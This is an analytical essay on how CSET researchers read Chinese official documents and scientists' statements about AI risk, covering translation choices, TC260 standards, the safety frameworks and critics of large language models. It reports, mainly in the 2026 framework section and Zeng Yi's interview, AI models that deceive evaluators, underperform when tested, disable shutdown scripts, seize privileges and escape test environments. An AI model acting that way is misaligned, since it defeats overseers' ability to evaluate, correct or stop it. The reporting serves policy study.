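# How CSET Analysts Read Chinese Expert and Official Views on AI Risk

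## CSET, its sources and the Chinese terms it translates

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. It translates Chinese policy documents on artificial intelligence into English and studies what Chinese scientists say, publish and build. For people who don't read Chinese, its work offers evidence on whether Chinese experts and officials are more concerned about misuse and social stability than about loss of control. The answer matters to anyone who hopes for an agreement with China about AI.

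Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Concern for social stability enters Chinese regulation largely as content risk, which regulators see as the risk that AI produces politically or socially forbidden material. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, includes an example of each. It asks companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people and copy itself (loss of control) and to watch for the use of AI to write malware (misuse). It also guides them on how a chatbot should handle questions about China's political system (content risk).

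### Who does the reading

CSET opened in January 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists that year's donors by size of gift. Google.org and Craig Falls each gave a million dollars or more. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and a million, as did the Hewlett, Smith Richardson and NobleReach foundations. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos each gave less than $100,000, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. CSET describes its approach as independent of governments, funders and ideology.

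CSET's audience probably shapes its work more than its donors do. Its staff brief congressional aides, American national security agencies and allied governments, and advise military leaders. These audiences care more about what China can build, and how soon, than about what it fears, which may be why CSET's evidence on Chinese fears is scattered across work written for other purposes.

Some of that evidence comes from CSET's translation programme, which Ben Murphy manages. The programme publishes English versions of Chinese standards, plans and articles. An outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, translated the TC260 standard. Each translation opens with a short CSET summary, followed by the Chinese title, author, source and a link to an archived copy of the original, so readers of Chinese can check the English.

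The rest comes from reports by William Hannas (CSET's lead analyst), Huey-Meei Chang (its senior specialist on Chinese science and technology) and their co-authors. Their main reports are about how China hopes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The reports do not cover how Chinese scientists rank risks, so any ranking drawn from them is an inference.

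Hannas was "formerly the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis", according to the author note in Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. Open-source analysis means drawing conclusions from published material such as policies, speeches, papers and news. He holds a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics and, according to his CSET staff page, *William Hannas*, began his career on submarines and breaking foreign ciphers. Chang began as a data analyst in Taiwan, then taught Chinese document analysis at US government agencies for twelve years, according to her page, *Huey-Meei Chang*.

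Hannas and Chang study Chinese AI and also advocate closer US monitoring of it. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues proposed a "watchboard", a system of databases and keyword alerts to track China's progress toward general AI, and hoped the US government would adopt something similar. The following year, Hannas told a House hearing that American efforts to monitor foreign science were "frankly pathetic", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. *Chinese Critiques* also closed by recommending better monitoring in January 2025, and that December Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, urged the United States and its allies to "ramp up" their monitoring.

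Analysts who want more monitoring have a reason to find things worth monitoring, and the 2022 report acknowledges that projects about China attract funding more easily than others. It also argues that good data would prevent panic, citing the alleged "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s. Any bias is therefore more plausibly toward capability than toward alarm, with analysts treating a Chinese laboratory's plans as news and its worries as background.

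### From a Chinese document to a claim about priorities

In 2022, to choose open-source documents, Hannas and colleagues began with lists of institutes, conference speakers and journal authors. They then searched databases of papers, news feeds and the web for Chinese and English keywords. They expected to settle on 100 to 200 terms, including some scientists' names.

A search like this can miss things entirely. In mid-2021 the team ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers they published in Chinese journals. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second for 2020, with 1,249 papers, and had ranked first in 2015. The team had followed Chinese AI for years without noticing the school's output. They had also seen two unusually large grants to brain researchers in Wuhan, one worth about $10.2 million when the average was near $118,000, but had set both aside as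 outliers.

The keywords can also mislead, because a list designed to find progress toward general AI may miss a scientist whose main worry is fraud or rumour. Beijing also does not always publish the texts that translators need. CSET translated a draft of the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* because it had found no public copy of the final version, which China had already issued in April 2025.

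The next step is translation, which risks replacing an ambiguous Chinese word with a more specific English one. CSET's translators flag such choices in footnotes, but anyone who quotes the English can easily omit the footnote.

The analyst also has to judge how much authority a source has. A TC260 "technical document" has less authority than a national standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes, notes that the technical document of February 2024 mentions long-term risks such as deceptive AI, but the first draft of the national standard developed from it does not. A reader who gave the two texts equal weight would overestimate the regulators' interest in loss of control.

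An individual's standpoint is harder to identify than a committee's. In January 2025 CSET translated Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. CSET's header lists the outlet as part of China News Service, a state agency that writes for overseas Chinese and for foreigners with ties to China. Zhu also sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body to the state. He founded his institute on the premise that large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, will not lead to human-level intelligence. When he criticises those models he may be giving a technical judgement, echoing policy, defending his budget or, quite possibly, doing all three.

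The last step, inferring priorities from words, is the weakest. Hannas and colleagues try to strengthen it by checking what scientists say against what they publish. For *Chinese Critiques* they gathered 78 papers, kept the 63 on topic, and picked out 24 that address the faults of LLMs. Several scientists who had criticised the models in public had written some of these papers. This is good evidence that the critics mean what they say, but it doesn't show how common their view is, because the team searched for papers on the subject and then selected the ones that fitted.

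A ranking of risks is even harder to infer. Official texts set out what companies must do, and a government may well regulate what it can measure and enforce before it regulates what it fears most. Omissions are also weak evidence. A standard for chatbots may leave out runaway AI because its drafters think the danger is remote, or because they think someone else is responsible for addressing it.

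### Anquan: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to separate the two, using "safety" for accidents and misbehaving systems and "security" for defence against people who attack or abuse them. As a result, TC260's February 2024 standard has two English titles. The cover of the Chinese original gives the committee's own, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. CSET's translators chose *Basic Safety Requirements*, explaining in a note that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. SESEC, a European project that reports on Chinese standardisation, kept "security", and so writes "model security" where CSET writes "model safety".

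A reader who sees the standard titled "Safety" will probably think of systems that go wrong, and may take it as a sign that Beijing shares Western researchers' worries about AI escaping human control. The title "Security" brings to mind hackers, spies and saboteurs, so the same text looks like evidence that China fears misuse and foreign interference.

Much of the standard concerns output that the Chinese state forbids. A chatbot that accurately answers a forbidden question has neither malfunctioned nor come under attack, so neither description fits very well. CSET's choice between the two English words is defensible, but "accidents or unforeseen problems" is an odd description of political speech. Content risk has no settled English label, so the word used depends on the translator.

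CSET's own usage also varies. In the standard's sentence about malware and biological or chemical weapons, the translators switch to "security risks". This follows their distinction between safety and security, but it hides from English readers that one Chinese word covers both. CSET is less consistent with the standard on training data. It called the draft "Safety Specifications", but in its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard that grew out of TC260's document, the training-data standard appears as "Security Specifications". Anyone who measured Chinese priorities by counting titles would count it under both safety and security.

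Chinese leaders often call for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and "controllable". Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy whom *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites, holds that in Communist Party usage the phrase has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over AI. On that reading, "controllable" refers to who owns and commands the technology, though an English reader may well take it to express a fear that AI will stop obeying its operators.

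Hannas and colleagues draw an inference from the same ambiguity in *Chinese Critiques*. They argue that large models are black boxes that resist censorship, and that the Chinese government's early concern with the *anquan* of LLMs "should be understood in this context". They may be right, but the word alone can't support the inference, because it would also appear in a text about sabotage or runaway machines. It helps to look past the title and check what each clause requires a company to prevent.

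### General-purpose AI or AGI

CSET's own publications differ in how they translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The phrase literally means "general artificial intelligence", but translators also render it as "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". In the Zhu interview, CSET's translator chose "general purpose" and explained that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, whereas "AGI" implies AI that resembles human cognition.

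The note cites Hannas and Chang's 2022 report, which does argue along these lines. Hannas and Chang rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and too closely tied to the human mind, with its emotions, consciousness and morality. They saw an advantage in the Chinese word order, which puts "general" before "artificial intelligence" and so describes a kind of AI that works across many tasks, without asserting a "general intelligence" modelled on ours. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, equal or exceed human intelligence.

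By November 2025 the emphasis had changed. Hannas and Chang told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They said that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they said. Their own vocabulary also changed. *Chinese Critiques* used "GAI", for "general artificial intelligence", expressly to avoid the human associations of "AGI", but eleven months later *China's Embodied AI* had "AGI" in its subtitle.

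The two positions are closer than they sound. In the note, the translator denies that Chinese writers usually mean a humanlike mind, but does not claim that their goals are modest. Hannas and Chang allowed in 2022 that the goal might lie beyond human ability. The two sides still disagree about whether the Chinese phrase, when used without explanation, means a human-level goal or just a versatile product. Hannas and Chang cite how much they have read but do not break it down by usage, so an outsider cannot tell whether scientists and officials use the phrase the same way.

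There are signs that they do not. A Beijing city government notice of May 2023 called for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", which applies the term to software that companies were already selling. But Chinese scientists who write in English often choose "AGI". The translator's note also fits Zhu's interview poorly, since he describes a system that sets its own tasks, acts on its own values and matches humans in what it can express, and he tests for it with a scale inspired by infant development. *Chinese Critiques* quotes with approval the Centre for the Governance of AI's remark that the right translation depends on context, and this seems the soundest rule.

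The translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* affects what readers can infer about how Chinese officials rank AI risks. Suppose a Chinese ministry publishes a plan for developing it that doesn't mention loss of control. If the term means versatile software, the omission is unremarkable, because nobody expects a customer-service model to escape human control. If it means AGI, the ministry has announced that it wants to build machines as capable as people without mentioning the danger that most troubles many Western researchers. The omission is then weak evidence that officials rank that danger low.

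## What translated official documents say about risk

Chinese regulators write about AI risk in two kinds of document. Their chatbot standards set out what companies must test and focus mainly on content risk. Their safety frameworks are nonbinding, and loss of control has become more prominent in them with each edition since 2024.

### The requirements for generative AI services

TC260's requirements went through four versions, and CSET translated all of them. The committee published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) in October 2023 and the finished technical document in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then turned it into a national standard. They released a draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), in May 2024 and the final version, *Cybersecurity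 Technology* (2025), in April 2025. The standard took effect in November 2025, and CSET published its English translation of the final version in May 2026.

The February 2024 document supports China's interim regulation on generative AI, which requires companies to file their services with the authorities. A company that files has to assess its service against the document and submit a report. The requirements are binding in practice, although the national standard's "GB/T" prefix marks it as recommended, not mandatory. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, points out that nobody can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and passing its standards.

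All four versions list 31 risks in five classes. The first class is content that violates "core socialist values", which covers incitement to subvert state power, harm to the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with these minimums for each type of risk:

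| Class of risk | Types | Keywords per type | Test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | none set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | none set | 20 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | none set | 20 |

The minimum numbers of test questions add up to 1,130, of which 850 concern values or discrimination. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, concludes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that political censorship is "the bottom line for this standard".

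To pass, a company must sample at least 1,000 of the test questions, and at least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Staff must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent free of those risks. The chatbot has to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second sample, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company has to train its chatbot to give acceptable answers on politics rather than refuse all such questions.

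The legal force of these numbers has varied. In the May 2024 draft, the two agencies moved the list of risks and the pass marks into appendices "for reference". In the final version, they put the 90 percent mark back into the main text as a requirement. They also wrote that the standard mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The standard thus defines a dangerous service by its political reach, so a far more capable model that a company used only in its own laboratory would fall outside it.

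### A sentence on long-term risks

The October 2023 draft did not mention long-term risks. In February 2024 TC260 added one sentence on deceptive and self-copying AI, malware and biological or chemical weapons. The sentence came with no test, keyword quota or pass mark. The May 2024 draft omitted it, and the agencies did not restore it to the introduction, the requirements or the list of risks in the final standard.

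CSET's summary of the February 2024 document lists one "notable addition" since the earlier draft, a requirement to assess the hardware and software supply chain. It doesn't mention the new sentence on long-term risks, which is the only reference to loss of control in the series.

The sentence may have been deleted because a national standard needs requirements that assessors can mark, and they can't mark a company on whether it "pays close attention" to something. The deletion might also mean that officials had lost interest, but in September 2024, four months after the deletion, TC260 listed much the same dangers in its first safety framework. That timing makes the first explanation more likely, though it doesn't prove it.

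### An interview and a plan for adoption

Two other CSET translations from 2025 say less about risk than their subjects might suggest. One is Yuan's article on the AI "narrative battle", an interview with Zhu Songchun that summarises one scientist's views and has no official force. Zhu warns that the United States has persuaded everyone else that big data, computing power and chips are barriers they cannot cross. He says this makes investors outside America cautious and sends capital to American companies. The article's only sentence on safety credits his test for general AI with offering "proactive solutions" to safety and governance problems. Zhu was speaking at an economic forum, so his silence about runaway AI is poor evidence that he doesn't worry about it. The article is better evidence of a worry about depending on foreign technology and ideas.

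The other is the "AI Plus" opinions, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Opinions of this kind direct ministries and local governments and do not regulate companies. Sheehan and Singer, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), describe the plan as a call to use AI for a massive upgrade of China's economy, society and government, and judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The plan supports that judgement, but because its purpose is to spread AI, it is a poor source on which risks worry the government.

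### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

TC260 has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week and under the CAC's guidance. None of the three versions is binding. The English versions are official. A note on the copy of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) republished by a European standards project confirms that the committee supplied the translation. TC260 therefore chose "safety" for *anquan* in the English title, whereas CSET made that choice in the chatbot standards.

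TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks. The first is that people cannot explain how algorithms reach their results. The risks from using AI begin with content safety. Under "real-world risks", the framework includes AI helping people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The last risk is that AI may become uncontrollable "in the future", by acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and trying to seize power from humans. TC260 put this under "ethical risks", next to changing attitudes to employment and fertility.

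TC260's list starts with risks inside the AI system and works outward to society, so a risk's position mostly reflects where it fits in that scheme. The position of loss of control therefore doesn't show that it was the committee's least concern. A list ranked by concern would be unlikely to put badly labelled training data ahead of chemical weapons, as this one does. The amount of text on a topic is also a poor guide to how much it worried the committee. The final chatbot standard gives more space to checking companies' copyright and staff-training records than to listing all eight political risks, because checking paperwork takes many steps to describe. TC260's proposed responses to each risk are more informative. It asked developers to keep sensitive data about weapons out of training, and it told users in critical sectors to keep AI under human control. It proposed no specific technical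 defence against an AI that tried to seize power.

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 included a system for grading risks by how intelligent an AI system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer report that it also had an appendix on trustworthy AI that began with human control, requiring that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that its attention to extreme risks was among the most important changes.

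Sheehan and Singer report that Version 2.0 of the framework also applies the phrase "loss of control" to expertise in missiles and weapons of mass destruction that terrorists might acquire through AI. Because that is misuse by people, counting the phrase would overstate how much the framework deals with AI systems that disobey humans.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what humans can foresee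 and control. TC260 thus treats the acceleration as a fact but the loss of control as an open question. It discusses this longer-term concern last in its account of new dangers, after automated cyberattacks and the spread of digital risks into the physical world.

The warning appears in the Chinese text as well as the English edition, so TC260 did not add it only for foreigners. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the columnist Thorbecke (2026) infers from the release of an English edition that the committee was writing for Western audiences, and it may have been. Sheehan and Singer had concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it at a Chinese event and not at the United Nations the following week.

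The bigger change is in the list of risks. In 2024 TC260 listed uncontrollable AI last, as a future possibility. In 2026 it also lists it as a present flaw in models, fourth after false output, unreliable safeguards and attacks through malicious instructions. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system privileges without permission, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse orders. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but this probably refers to a July 2026 incident that Thorbecke describes, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging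 Face, an American AI company.

The list of risks from using AI now begins with agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Next are embodied AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment, and cyberattacks, including those an agent launches without orders while doing a legitimate job. An appendix on managing agents fills nine of the Chinese edition's 48 pages. A change of order between editions is better evidence of concern than the order in any one edition, because somebody had to decide to make the change. Even so, the change may reflect developments in the technology rather than a new fear. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), attributed the focus on agents to the shift since late 2025 from models that answer questions to models that act.

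TC260 still lists illegal output among the harms that bad training data can cause and calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". One of its five principles covers preventing both loss of control and misuse, and includes a commitment to keep AI under human control at all times.

### Information control or loss of control

Sheehan and Singer interpret this material differently from the China Media Project. In an article from the second half of 2025, the China Media Project warned Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, against believing that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. In its view, the Chinese state puts the regime's political security first. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about weapons and loss of control, alongside an "unwavering" focus on content.

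The China Media Project makes the stronger case on binding rules. It examined both the standard and a set of sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". The project's researchers also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock replies about the government's good work. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. Three chatbots are a small sample, but the test shows how companies' products behave, which official texts cannot show.

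The argument that "safety" means only control of information fits the frameworks much less well. TC260 describes a model that disables its own shutdown script, and it would have no reason to do so if the argument were right, because such a model poses no particular threat to censorship. Version 3.0 came out almost a year after Sheehan and Singer's article and goes further in the direction they described. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge, however, that political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so.

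It is still disputed whether guidance on loss of control will turn into rules. There is some precedent. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these have since taken effect. However, these are again content rules, covering the labelling of AI-generated content. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks, which could eventually allow regulators to address loss of control. Wen told CCTV News that regulators can already use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies, although it is not compulsory.

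Binding rules are stronger evidence of priority than guidance because enforcing them burdens companies that the state badly wants to succeed. TC260 can add a paragraph about runaway AI to its framework with little effort, but to enforce the chatbot standard, the state has to make Chinese companies buy filters, hire reviewers and delay launches. So far it has imposed those burdens mainly to control content. Rules are still imperfect evidence, since officials can test for a forbidden opinion more easily than for a hidden goal. Some rules may also go unenforced, and CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the final standard are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. A requirement to test models for resistance to shutdown, with a pass mark and a penalty, would be much stronger evidence than another edition of the framework that loss of control had become a priority.

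### Beijing's position in autumn 2026

Version 3.0 appeared while Beijing was responding to warnings from American AI researchers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers in China had been preparing for some of the same risks. A CNA article with the same title (2026) reported that they largely see AI as powerful but governable. According to Thorbecke, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and regarded calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Yet President Xi Jinping has said, most recently to President Trump, that "AI must be kept under human control".

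These statements are compatible because a government can believe that AI might escape control and also that engineers and regulators can prevent this without slowing development, particularly if it suspects that those asking for a pause want to stay ahead. Version 3.0 takes much the same position, making innovation the first priority on the condition that humans keep control.

In November the language became stronger. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an article about an "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than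 a change of policy. Four days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

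## What Chinese scientists and defence writers say

Several Chinese scientists have named AI dangers that no regulator yet knows how to test for. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls loss of control the core risk of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University wants a ban on AI that copies itself or seeks power, though he has also backed a statement that treats misuse as the more immediate danger. CSET's main report on Chinese scientists' opinions quotes both men, but on a different subject.

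### The critics of large language models

In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas and colleagues ask how Chinese scientists criticize LLMs as a path to AGI, and how China is managing the models' alleged shortcomings. They answer the first question mainly with public statements by seven prominent scientists, five of whom want to add to LLMs rather than abandon them.

Tang Jie founded the AI company Zhipu and has designed several LLMs. He expects larger models to keep improving but doubts that size alone will produce AGI. He thinks a human-level system must be "embodied in the world" and that brain research may show how to build one. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, says LLMs use computing power inefficiently and do not "truly understand the physical world". He also cites problems with tokenization, the splitting of text into units, which is harder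 in Chinese because the script has no spaces between words. He would combine the models with physical laws and with knowledge graphs, which are structured stores of facts. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expects scale to keep helping. He wants to combine LLMs with brain-inspired systems and with embodied AI that processes input from several senses in real time.

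Xu Bo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming object to how LLMs learn. LLMs grow by adding neurons, layers and connections, whereas a brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised modules. Xu and Pu would improve or replace backpropagation, a resource-intensive way of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, with rules closer to those of living brains. They still think LLMs can grow toward AGI by interacting with an environment.

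Zhu Songchun thinks LLMs are a dead end. He compares China's achievements in LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon, and says the models cannot be interpreted, may leak data and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. Zeng Yi holds a similar view. He is building a platform on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange timed pulses much as nerve cells do, and believes people can build truly beneficial AI only by mirroring the brain and its evolution.

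Hannas and colleagues find that China supports several routes to AGI at once. The government evidence they cite looks more like hedging than a turn away from LLMs. They analyse a section of the Beijing city notice of May 2023 in which four of the five items concern LLMs and the fifth calls for "new paths" such as embodied and brain-inspired AI.

### How accurately the report records them

Zhang (2024), *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), is a good check on the report because it sets out his views in Chinese and dates from June 2024, the same month as the fireside chat that Hannas and colleagues quote. Zhang predicts that large models will be the main technical and industrial route for the next ten years. He draws an arrow from them to AGI, which he expects in 15 to 20 years. He also thinks that new designs may overturn the transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs,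 within five years. His complaints are genuine, but he still expects AI to develop mainly through large models.

On CSET's website, Hannas and colleagues write that "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" regard relying on large generative models alone as "ill-advised". Read narrowly, that is true of Zhang, but it suggests that he rejected these models, which he never did. In the report itself, they claim only that "an influential part of China's AI community" shares Western critics' misgivings, which fits the quotations better.

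Hannas and colleagues' quotation from Zeng has a different weakness. It dates from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and doesn't mention LLMs. But they placed him correctly. The following July, he told the UN Security Council that generative AI systems only "seem to be intelligent" and have no real understanding, which supports their reading more clearly.

They also looked for the same doubts in published research. They searched CSET's corpus of scholarly literature for papers since 2021 that had mainly Chinese authors and mentioned both AGI and LLMs, which gave them 35. Web searches, mostly of Chinese institutes' sites, added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 papers as off topic, and the team's subject expert chose 24 of the remaining 63 as examples.

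The report chose its examples, so they cannot show how common the doubts are, and it does not say how many of the other 39 papers were optimistic. The keyword search probably also missed many engineers who build LLMs but don't write about AGI. Not every example is sceptical. One covers more efficient ways to fine-tune large models, and the Chinese title of another says that models like ChatGPT have opened a huge new space for research in economics and the social sciences. Researchers who try to fix a technology's flaws often still believe in it. At least six of the 24 papers also list Zhu as an author, so a quarter of the sample may reflect one man's research programme. To learn how common the doubts are, someone would have to draw a random sample of Chinese papers on LLMs and have several readers classify them by a fixed rule.

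The critics are concentrated in Beijing because the whole field is, so the sample's geography is just as easy to over-read. Six Beijing institutions or groups account for 57 of the 75 Chinese affiliations listed, or 76 percent, led by Peking University with 18, Tsinghua with 11 and Zhu's institute with 10. An earlier CSET study of a much larger set of Chinese papers on general AI found Beijing institutes on 70 percent of them.

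### Whether the critics were right

Hannas and colleagues went further than most of the scientists they quoted. They wrote that LLMs had "no explicit mechanisms" for reasoning or for separating facts from hallucinations, and that there was "no theoretical basis" for expecting reasoning to emerge as models got better at predicting the next word. They granted that OpenAI's o1, then new, had improved, probably by working through problems in steps, but thought it still lacked a "reasoning engine".

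This judgement soon proved wrong in mathematics. In July 2025 LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, a gold-medal score. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved major open problems. A system that can produce such proofs can reason, whether or not anyone can identify the part that does the reasoning. Zhu's claim that LLMs lack mathematical reasoning is wrong for the same reason.

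The critics can reply that developers no longer rely on size alone. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them use tools and more computation when answering. Tang, Zhang and Huang had said that LLMs would need additions, although they mostly meant bodies, senses and brain-like circuits. Zhu's narrower claim that enlarging existing models cannot achieve AGI has not been disproved either, because nobody has tested size by itself.

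The complaint about reliability has aged better. TC260's framework of September 2026 still lists false output among the flaws of AI models.

### From doubts about LLMs to fears about control

Scientists who think LLMs cannot reason have little cause to fear that one will outwit its operators, but some of the faults listed by the LLM critics CSET cites are still reasons to worry. Zhu calls the models uninterpretable, and Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says they cannot identify when or why they are wrong. People who cannot see what a machine is doing can lose control of it even if it is not very intelligent.

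*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter Logogram, translates a 2022 speech by Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research at Tsinghua. Zhang had expected people to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but he said "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". At the time, he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons but thought deepfake fraud was already serious. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such problems.

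Zhang Bo was describing neural networks that are hard to steer, which is a very different problem from an AI that resists shutdown. Hannas and colleagues also use "uncontrollability" loosely. They refer to the "inherent uncontrollability" of large statistical models, and cite a 2021 paper by Zou Xu, Tang Jie and others on making a model's text follow its prompt more closely. Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

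Three of the seven critics, Huang, Zeng and Zhang Yaqin, have nevertheless warned of loss of control in the stronger sense. Huang asked as early as 2015 whether a machine "superbrain" would be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AGI, including a machine consciousness that people could not control. He signed the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing progress on capabilities, although Logogram notes that the Beijing academy he founded has produced little safety research.

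### Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin on the worst risks

Zeng also signed the pause letter. He told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, that generative AI was developing fast enough to turn potential risks into real ones within weeks. He thought six months was too short to prepare but better than nothing, and said that the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

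Zeng's best-known warning comes from his July 2023 briefing to the Security Council, which he published as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). He said that AI poses a risk of human extinction in the short term, because people have found no way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses, and in the long term, because nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind. A United Nations press summary confirms that he made the extinction remark in the chamber. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that he presented the speech as his "personal view", so it is not evidence of Beijing's position.

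In the same briefing, Zeng denied that current AI is truly intelligent. He sees no conflict between the two claims. On a slide in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he asks what people should do about machine intelligence that only seems intelligent and "may be Very Risky". He considers a system's lack of understanding part of the danger, because the system can affect human lives without grasping what life or death is.

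He came closest to ranking the risks in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), an interview that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed in January 2026. He says the core risk is a failure of alignment, in which the system's goals diverge from human values, together with loss of control. He regards privacy leaks and false information as short-term problems that developers can handle by repeatedly attacking, defending and re-evaluating their models. He doubts that today's training on human feedback will work on a superintelligence. He also cites research in which current LLMs used deception to avoid replacement and hid misbehaviour when they noticed they were being tested.

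This reverses the order of the binding chatbot rules, which focus on model outputs. But the interviewer had asked about superintelligence, and a question about chatbots might have drawn a different answer. Zeng also heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, so his career depends on the subject as much as Zhu's depends on alternatives to LLMs.

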